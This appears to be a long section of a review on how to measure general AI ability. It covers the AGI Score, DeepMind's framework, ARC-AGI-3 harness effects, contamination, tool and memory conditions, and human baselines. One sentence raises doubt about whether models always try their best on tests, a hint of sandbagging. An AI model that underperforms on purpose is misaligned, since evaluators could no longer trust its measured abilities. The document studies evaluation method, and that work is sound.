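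Other zeros only mean that a model missed a pass mark. To get any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucination, a system needs a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without looking anything up. A model with a rate of 6% would get the same zero as one with a rate of 60%. Similarly, GPT-4 got zero for on-the-spot reasoning because it fell short on all five abilities, which doesn't mean it couldn't reason at all.

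These results date from October 2025, and GPT-5 is now several generations old. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no later model seems to have a published AGI Score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) covers some newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it uses their results on 17 other benchmarks, so those results can't be added to the table.

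Current models would surely score higher than GPT-5 on some of the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their adaptation task as related to ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra's strong results on those games suggest that a current model would probably earn the point for adaptation. The score for long-term memory storage is harder to guess without running the delayed tests.

### Specifying tasks instead of a dataset

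Most AI benchmarks are fixed datasets of questions that a program can mark. Hendrycks and colleagues instead specify tasks and offer questions only as examples. For instance, a grader can test proofreading with any document that contains typos. They also name datasets for many tasks, though they usually treat a good score on one as necessary but not sufficient to show that the system can do the task.

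They chose this approach partly because datasets become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. Artificial Analysis replaced three widely used tests in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index because the top models had largely mastered them, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The leading model scored 51 on the new version, which left plenty of room for improvement, but replacing tests makes it harder to compare scores between versions.

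A task specification allows a grader to move to a harder test without changing the definition of the ability, but scores from the two tests may not be comparable. If someone in 2027 tests deduction with something harder than LogiQA 2.0, a model could score lower than GPT-5 did and still be better at deduction.

Another problem with datasets is contamination, which happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then remember answers that it couldn't have worked out. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes train on data that is very similar or identical to the tests. They advise graders to rephrase the questions or use similar but different ones. In the travel puzzle, a grader could change the cities, the lengths of the stays and the date of the meeting. A model that can plan should still solve the puzzle, but one that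 has memorised the answer will probably repeat the original itinerary.

Another defence is to keep some questions secret, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their Raven's puzzles. Scale Labs keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and periodically uses it to measure how far models have overfitted to the public set. If a model got 60% on the public questions and 45% on private ones of equal difficulty, most of the 15-point gap would probably be due to contamination.

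The main drawback of specifying tasks is that the marks depend on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different AGI Scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. The 3 points for generating images and videos and the 3 for the system's voice have no numerical pass mark. The grader has to decide whether speech sounds natural or robotic, and whether a conversation has too many interruptions. GPT-5 got 4 of these 6 points, so a very harsh grader could have given it a total of 53% and a very generous one 59%. A gap of two or three points between models marked by different people therefore means little. The rise from 27% to 57% is much too large to be explained by differences in grading.

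Google DeepMind's framework relies less on the individual grader's judgment. Burnell and colleagues want tests that are independently verified and held out, meaning developers can't see the questions or train on them. They also want tasks that vary in difficulty and format. Difficulty has to vary because they plan to place each system within the range of human performance. If every adult could solve every task, the test couldn't distinguish the 20th percentile from the 80th. Varying the format guards against a system that does well only on, say, multiple-choice questions, where it can eliminate wrong answers.

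Two laboratories that run the same held-out test should get similar results, which is a clear advantage over the AGI Score. However, outsiders can't read the secret questions to judge whether they test the right ability, so they have to trust whoever verifies them. Held-out tests can also become saturated. When DeepMind published the framework in March 2026, good tests for half of its faculties didn't yet exist.

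### The contest for missing tests

DeepMind asked the public to write the tasks. It ran a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with a separate track for each of the five neglected faculties. Burnell and colleagues announced prizes of $10,000 for the top two entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. According to one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the premise was that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

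Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive functions track, consists of simple turn-based games. One of its two designers explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that a good test game should have easy rules and an obvious best strategy. If a model loses such a game, it is more likely because the model lacks the ability being tested than because the game is complex.

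In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, sometimes without announcement. In one unannounced version, the model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", then kept building. A written question about sunk costs might not have revealed this weakness, because the model could describe its error but didn't act on it.

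The battle games pit three creatures against three others, and the player has to find out by trial which types beat which. In one game, Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, found the ideal match on its third turn but then went back to testing its other creatures. It settled on a choice at about turn 13, just as the game reversed which types were effective, and it didn't explore again. All five people who tried these games found them trivial.

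Running the games was expensive. Each of the eight variants had 100 scenarios, and a game could last more than 20 turns, so a single model might have to produce some 16,000 responses. To save money, the designers stopped a game once the model could no longer win. In the farm games, they also awarded a win as soon as the model switched to the right strategy, because models that did so nearly always went on to win. This is reasonable for a test of flexibility, but it gives a model credit for a plan it hasn't carried out.

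The same designer also describes a way to test metacognition by offering models a bet on each question instead of asking how confident they are. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. A player who wants to win the most should answer only if the chance of being right is above 75%, because at exactly 75% the expected gain (0.75 × $1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × $3). By varying the stakes, the tester can infer the model's confidence from which bets it accepts. This inference assumes that the model is trying to maximise its winnings, and the designer wasn't sure that models always try their best in a test.

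Turn Bench's designer acknowledges that it doesn't closely resemble real work and that nobody has shown that the results stay the same when the prompts change. Five testers are enough to show that people can play the games, but far too few to determine which percentile a model has reached.

Another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested metacognition in seven models, with 100 items and three runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and Gemma-3-27B lowest, at 0.30. Such scores can rank models, but they are evidence about human-level ability only if a good sample of people has taken the same test. The contest produced at least one promising way to test a neglected faculty, but Turn Bench would need much more work to meet DeepMind's own requirements.

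### One right answer or sixteen

Even with the tasks fixed, the result depends on how often a model has to get them right. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

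The researchers, all at Google, began by collecting social media posts in which people had shown new models making silly mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 questions, taken from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Many of these questions tested several skills at once, so the researchers divided the material into 23 narrower abilities, 20 of which are in the final exam. They then wrote new questions, each aimed at a single ability. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

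The exam consists of 136 families of four questions. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Only about a fifth of the questions are public, which limits contamination. Kelly and colleagues marked the answers in several ways, with these results for the top five models:

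| Marking rule | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Able to succeed within four tries | 100% |
| Right on every repeat and every variation | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The exam is saturated under the most lenient rule, but even the best model, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, fails on about one family in thirteen under the strictest. The choice of rule matters far more for weaker models. The gap between the lenient and strict results ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

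The top models' errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Each family has four questions, and models tried each question four times, making 16 answers. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better than this. Many of the families where their errors are concentrated are probably visual, since visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

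The choice of rule could easily change an AGI Score. If a grader used these questions to test an ability with a pass mark of 85%, all five top models would pass on a single try, but at least one would fail if every repeat and variation had to be right. The strict rule amounts to a systematic version of the robustness checks that Hendrycks and colleagues leave to the grader. The strict rule suits work that nobody will check, such as reading thousands of invoices. A single try, or even the best of several, may be enough when wrong answers are easy to spot and discard.

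The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam is much harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions would be. The figure of 86% therefore doesn't mean that the best models fail at 14% of simple tasks in general. A fair comparison would mark people under the same strict rule, and they would lose marks too, because someone who has to count coffee mugs again and again will eventually miscount.

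## Fixing the test conditions: tools, memory and time

A system's test score depends on the test conditions as well as the underlying model. A calculator would let a system pass an arithmetic test without doing the arithmetic itself, and a system that can consult its old notes may pass a memory test that the model alone would fail. Benchmark builders therefore have to fix these conditions before they can compare the score with anything else.

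Many of the conditions depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, instructions and tools during a test. The harness also determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Testers set the reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before answering, and limits on time and money. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented example of how much these choices matter, because ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs it, has tested the same model in several ways.

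### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container, that another applies paint, and that the aim is to recreate a pattern in the top left corner. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier. Nothing moves until the player acts, so the games don't test reflexes.

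The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed when they first played the game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it and uses the middle one as the baseline. It then calculates:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives examples for a level with a baseline of 10 actions. A system scores 100% if it also takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. A system that beats the baseline can score at most 115% on the level, which stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

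Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. The total score is the average over all the games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for an hour before each move without losing any points, so the score measures how much experience a system needs, not its speed or cost.

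A score of 100% is also well above what the average person achieves. ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco and accepted a game if at least two of about ten people finished it. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Each level's baseline reflects the typical successful player, because people who fail the level don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

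The forum user momom2 objected that ARC Prize sets the human score at 100% by definition without reporting people's average score. This is a fair criticism of the slogan that the games are "100% solvable by humans", which is true only in the sense that somebody solved each game. ARC Prize originally used a stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level, but moved to the median in April 2026 because one lucky player could distort it.

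### Why one model got two scores

In the spring of 2026, the best models scored below 1% on these games. Claude Opus 4.6 led at the launch in March with 0.5%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined where the two later models went wrong. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It kept applying that assumption on the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, and never recovered.

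Some of the trouble came from the harness. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

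OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. The headline's claim is weaker, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on a private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games easier than the private set, while its current testing policy calls them harder.

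When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize used two harnesses to run it on the 55 semi-private games it uses to test commercial models. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
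|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the standard harness, Astra had to write down everything it would need later. It kept notes in its own dense shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and had to work out again anything it had left out. With the adapter, it could continue its reasoning from where it had stopped. On games it solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from retained reasoning and how much from compaction, because the adapter changes both at once.

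The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Effort affects scores a great deal with the standard harness, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, effort makes almost no difference, and the small differences that remain may be chance because ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting.

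Runs with more effort usually cost less, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while a human tester received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 cap that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a semi-private run.

ARC Prize regards the standard harness as the fairer way to compare companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the adapter seems more suitable for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. With the adapter at max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

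The harness can even change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2, without naming the harness. It also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which overstates the progress between July and September. The score on the standard harness still made a remarkable rise in those two months, from about 8% to 63%.

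OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening summary without mentioning the harness. The Next Web centred its coverage on this omission in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But neither score would settle whether Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and repeated this when Astra achieved one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

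### Harnesses built for the test

A provider adapter is a general product feature, but other harnesses contain advice on how to play, so the score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote them. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers developed the harness on a few public games, and its strategies worked on some unfamiliar games but not on others.

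In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then used the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus scored below 80. The reported score of roughly 99% therefore combines results from two models and counts the higher of two scores for each rerun game.

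Retrying low-scoring games can raise a system's average considerably. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on any game, so its average is 80. If the testers rerun every game that scored 60 once and keep the better result, half of those scores rise to 100 and the average becomes 90, although the system is no more capable.

Tools raise a similar problem. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other programs for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of Astra and its tools.

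### Which workarounds count

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a strength in one area to hide a serious weakness in another. For example, a long context window lets a model get by without long-term memory, and external search makes up for unreliable recall. They argue that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of general ability, so their storage tests exclude external tools. GPT-5's score of zero for storage therefore describes the model alone, not what a product built on it could remember.

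It is hard to decide what counts as a workaround. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This could be seen as using a strength in writing to make up for weak reasoning, but the AGI Score allows it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which automatically sets how long the model reasons. The amount of computation can't distinguish workarounds from permitted methods either, since a long chain of thought also takes a lot of computation.

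A more defensible line would depend on where the information comes from. A chain of thought contains only what the model has produced, while a search brings in facts from outside. Similarly, people sitting an exam may think for as long as time allows, but they may not look things up. A file of notes that the system wrote last week is harder to classify, because the system produced the content but stored it outside the model.

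Switching off components also assumes that an AI has a core which can be tested alone. An AGI might instead consist of several parts, none of which is intelligent on its own. If one of those parts were an external memory, the system could remember everything its users told it and still get zero for storage, so it could never reach 100%, however capable it became. This is a serious objection to treating 100% as a requirement for AGI. It matters less if the aim is to find out what the model lacks, because developers need to know whether the system's memory depends on an external tool.

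Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. Even if the parts could be separated, testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain also consists of specialised modules.

They acknowledge that their approach makes the same model appear more intelligent when it has a better harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They therefore want evaluators to decide which tools to allow in each test, and to give human participants the same ones.

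These approaches answer different questions:

| Condition | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| External tools and stored memory off | What the model can do or retain by itself |
| Whole system with its built-in tools | What the product can do, whichever part does the work |
| The same minimal harness for every model | How well models cope without their developers' support software |
| Provider's own memory management | How well a model works in the setting its developer designed for it |
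| Harness built for the test | The model plus its designers' knowledge of the test |

Running the affected domains twice, once with the tools on and once with them off, is probably the most informative choice for a composite based on human abilities. If a system scores 9 out of 10 for storage with its memory tool and 0 without it, readers should see both scores.

### Memory that outlasts the context window

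The choice matters most for storage, because many agents built in 2026 keep their own files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model's weights during a game. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the context window fills up and the model has to continue in a new one. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running an open-weight model on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that also lets a model store memories and write reusable skills, and lets it revise its own instructions as it plays.

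Under Burnell and colleagues' framework, this could count as memory regardless of how the system stores the information. It isn't yet evidence that such systems would pass the AGI Score's storage tests, which require recalling something learned at least two days earlier, because Frieder's agents only had to remember a game they were still playing.

Files would make some of the storage tests trivial, because a system that saves a phone number on Monday can copy it out on Thursday. Other tests would still be difficult. Suppose a user planning a holiday mentions that she is allergic to nuts, and three days later asks for a cake recipe. The system has to recognise that the remark is worth saving, and then look it up without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tasks include this kind of unprompted use of a person's preferences. Files can also preserve mistakes. If Opus 4.7 had saved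 its theory about teleporting, it would have started the next session with the same false belief.

If the grader allowed a memory tool, a system that otherwise matched GPT-5 could raise its AGI Score from 57% to as much as 67% by passing every storage test. Someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the system was a better model, even though only the test rules had changed.

### What a published score must state

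ARC Prize publishes the configuration of each model it tests, labels its ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and declares any extra tools. For a composite, the conditions can differ between domains, so its builders should state the following for each one:

- The exact version of the model, and any other models that contributed to the result.
- The harness, including what it keeps between requests, what happens when the context window is full, and whether its designers had seen the test.
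- The tools available, such as web search or code execution, and whether the people in the human baseline had them too.
- What was in the system's stored memory at the start, what it could add, and when the testers erased it.
- The reasoning effort. If the system chose this itself, as GPT-5 did in Auto mode, the report should say so.
- The limits on time, actions and spending, together with the time and money the test actually took.
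- The number of runs, and the rule for choosing which result to report.
- The version of the test and its scoring rules, and whether the tasks were public or private.

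## Measuring people and placing the machine among them

Whether a system is said to have reached "human level" depends on which people its testers chose, how they measured them, and how they compared the two sets of scores. Changing any one of these choices can move the same system from below human level to above it.

### Which people

Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 reasoning tasks. The table compares it with four groups of people, whose scores are hypothetical and normally distributed.

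| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Share of the group that the system outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 15 | 75% |
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 54 | 14 | 67% |
| Adults with a university degree | 63 | 12 | 40% |
| Specialists in reasoning tasks | 80 | 8 | Under 1% |

The system outperforms three quarters of adults but does worse than almost every specialist, so its developer and a critic could each truthfully cite a different comparison.

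Burnell and colleagues propose the second group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to finishing high school in the US). They want to cover a wide range of human ability, but also to learn how systems will handle real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people gain through schooling and fully develop only as adults. The drawback is that this group differs between countries. It includes almost all adults where nearly everyone finishes school, but may be an educated minority elsewhere.

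Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult" as their standard but tested no sample of such adults. They say they chose abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not a college degree. This standard is higher than the definition suggests. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles, so at most a tenth of the group used to set that percentile could score 100% overall. A typical graduate would presumably lose points in several domains, but nobody knows how many. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of a typical person's ability.

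Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI instead of a specialist would naturally compare it with experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists average about 70% and leading models had reached 85% to 88%, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). However, a composite that used chemists as the baseline for chemistry and musicians as the baseline for hearing would compare the machine with a group of experts whose combined standard no single person could meet.

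Many AI researchers test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Romero and colleagues would rather use the world's population, on a logarithmic scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers used language models to estimate how one would do. They gave the model a question, the share of a known group that had answered it correctly, and a description of that group. The model then had to adjust for differences between the group and humanity as a whole, such as age, schooling, language and health. To check the method, the researchers had models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members.

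On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while assuming that everyone would do as well as the subgroup gave an error of about 7 points. But on TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren's mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the results worse on TIMSS, which is the better guide to how it would work worldwide because it is the more international test. For now, results measured on a sample of a clearly described group are better evidence than an estimate for everyone.

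### Running a baseline

Many benchmark builders report too little about the people they tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The problem extends beyond vision. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

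To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues tested people on 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They varied how long people saw each picture and whether they read the question first.

| Picture shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Models that did better, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% | 13 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% | Not stated |
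| As long as the person wanted | After the picture | 75.8% | Not stated |
| As long as the person wanted | Before the picture | 81.0% | 6 |

Whether seven of the 20 models were above or below human level therefore depended on how people had viewed the pictures. Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because it is closest to how models are tested, but people can do better than they did in that condition. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, its creators reported a human score of 98.95%. Participants in the new study reached only 60.6% in the most favourable condition, where guessing would have given 50%. They couldn't zoom in, which probably explains much of the gap.

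Running a baseline starts with recruiting people from the chosen group and recording who drops out. In the main online study, 188 people on Prolific, a recruitment site, passed the initial screening. Ten of them didn't consent or had eyesight problems, 25 couldn't calibrate their screens, 33 didn't finish within 140 minutes, and 20 belonged to a pilot study, which left 100. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they can bias the sample. If slower people were more likely to run out of time, for instance, the remaining 100 would be better at the task than the group the researchers set out to measure.

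Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend a small pilot to check that people understand the instructions, that the work isn't too tiring and that the pay is fair. Members of the research team shouldn't serve as participants. The main study should give people and machines the same tasks where possible, or tasks matched for type and difficulty. Burnell and colleagues also recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools.

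Giving people and models the same tasks doesn't remove every difference between them. People, unlike models, get tired, so a ten-domain battery should be split into sessions unless stamina is part of what it measures. The delayed memory tests in the AGI Score would be particularly awkward to give to people, because they would have to come back after 48 hours or a week. Those who returned would probably be more conscientious than those who didn't.

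People, like models, may also have seen the questions before. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested 473 British and American adults on Prolific with CRT2, a short test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 75% of them had already seen it. The researchers used the number of questions each person had seen to estimate what they would have scored if they had seen none. New questions would be better, because this estimate can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from other differences between frequent participants and newcomers.

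Online participants don't always pay attention. If 80 people answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly while another 20 click at random and get 50%, the average is 74%. A machine that scores 76% would then appear to beat people, even though it does worse than those who were trying. Researchers therefore add questions with obvious answers to catch people who aren't reading. Kang and colleagues used eight of these checks. Of the 100 people in their main sample, 84 passed all eight and nobody failed more than two.

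Attention checks can remove people who are trying but find the task hard. This is a particular problem for Burnell and colleagues' framework, because attention is one of its ten faculties. If the researchers exclude everyone who loses concentration, they remove the bottom of the distribution they want to measure. They could reduce the problem by using checks only to detect random clicking and reporting the results with and without the people who failed.

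Pay affects effort too. Kang and colleagues paid $14 an hour, which rewards people for taking part but not for doing well. A bonus for correct answers, like the one ARC Prize paid for each completed game, gives people a reason to persist. A laboratory usually works hard to get the best from its model, so a baseline from people with little incentive to try is likely to overstate how well the model compares with humans.

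A good human baseline is affordable. Paying 1,000 people $15 an hour to spend five hours each on the ten domains would cost $75,000. Some of ARC Prize's individual runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more than half that amount.

The final step is to publish enough detail for readers to judge the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for:

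- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- statistics on their performance
- the resources they could use
- any differences between their test and the AI's
- an explanation if there was no human baseline.

A composite should also publish the exclusions, the pay, the spread of scores and, ideally, each person's anonymised results on every domain.

### How many people

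If a system truly outperforms a share p of the population, and the researchers test n people chosen at random, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| People tested | Error near the median | Error near the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |

The measured percentile will be within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, except in small samples or near either end of the scale. With a sample of 100 people, a system measured at the 50th percentile could therefore be anywhere from about the 40th to the 60th. With 1,000 people, the range is roughly 47 to 53.

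A sample of 100 people contains only about one above the 99th percentile, so an error that looks small near the top can still matter. A system truly at the 97th percentile has about a one in five chance of beating at least 99 of the 100. Telling a very good system from an exceptional one therefore takes a much larger sample than telling whether a system is above average.

Sampling error is also more likely to change the result when a system has to pass in every domain. If a system is at the 55th percentile in all ten domains, and the testers recruit a separate group of 100 people for each, it has about an 84% chance of appearing above the median in any one domain but only about an 18% chance of doing so in all ten (0.84¹⁰). With 1,000 people per domain, the chance of appearing above the median in all ten is over 99%.

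These figures account only for random sampling error. If the sample doesn't represent the intended population, adding more people chosen the same way won't remove the bias. Burnell and colleagues point to further sources of uncertainty, including badly written tasks, tasks that fail to isolate the intended ability, and randomness in an AI system's answers.

### Three ways to compare the scores

There are three common ways to express the machine's position relative to people. The simplest is the share of people it outperforms, which Burnell and colleagues use for their capability profiles.

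The standardised distance is the machine's score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. IQ scales work this way.

The human-normalised score comes from research on Atari video games:

100 × (machine − random) ÷ (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, so random play gets 0% and matching the human reference gets 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* used this scale for DQN, an agent that learned to play the games from the pixels on the screen. The human reference was a professional games tester.

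The three measures can give very different impressions of the same result, as this hypothetical example shows.

| | Ordinary test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 70 | 96 |
| Standard deviation of human scores | 10 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Machine's score | 85 | 92 |
| **Share of people outperformed** | 93% | 2% |
| **Standardised distance** | +1.5 | −2.0 |
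| **Human-normalised score** | 133% | 94% |

On the easy test, the machine does worse than nearly everyone, even though its human-normalised score is 94%. Four extra errors per hundred tasks may not matter to a buyer, but they should matter to someone asking whether the machine is as reliable as a person.

Percentiles become uninformative at a test's maximum score. If 40% of people get full marks, a machine with full marks outperforms only 60%, although nobody did better. Counting half of the ties as wins would put it at the 80th percentile, so researchers should state how they treat ties. Either way, the test can't show whether the machine is slightly or vastly better than the best people.

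Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, for six models from around 2024. Several reached the maximum score of 150 for working memory. The human test's longest sequences have only eight or nine items, so it can't distinguish a model that can handle ten from one that can handle a thousand.

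In perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles, five of the six models scored below the 1st percentile. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81 (10th percentile), compared with 145 (99.9th percentile) on the verbal section. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The comparison with people was also less direct than the percentiles imply, because the human norms come from a different task. An examiner normally reads the number sequences aloud, and the person has to remember them. The researchers gave the models the test as text or image prompts, and a model that receives a sequence as text can still refer to it while it answers.

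*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) adds the more basic objection that human psychometric tests assume the test-taker comes from a population of human adults. A machine's percentile, like the IQ score of Sanghi and Dowe's program, measures its performance on one test but gives little information about its other abilities. Claude's verbal score, for example, did not predict its visual score.

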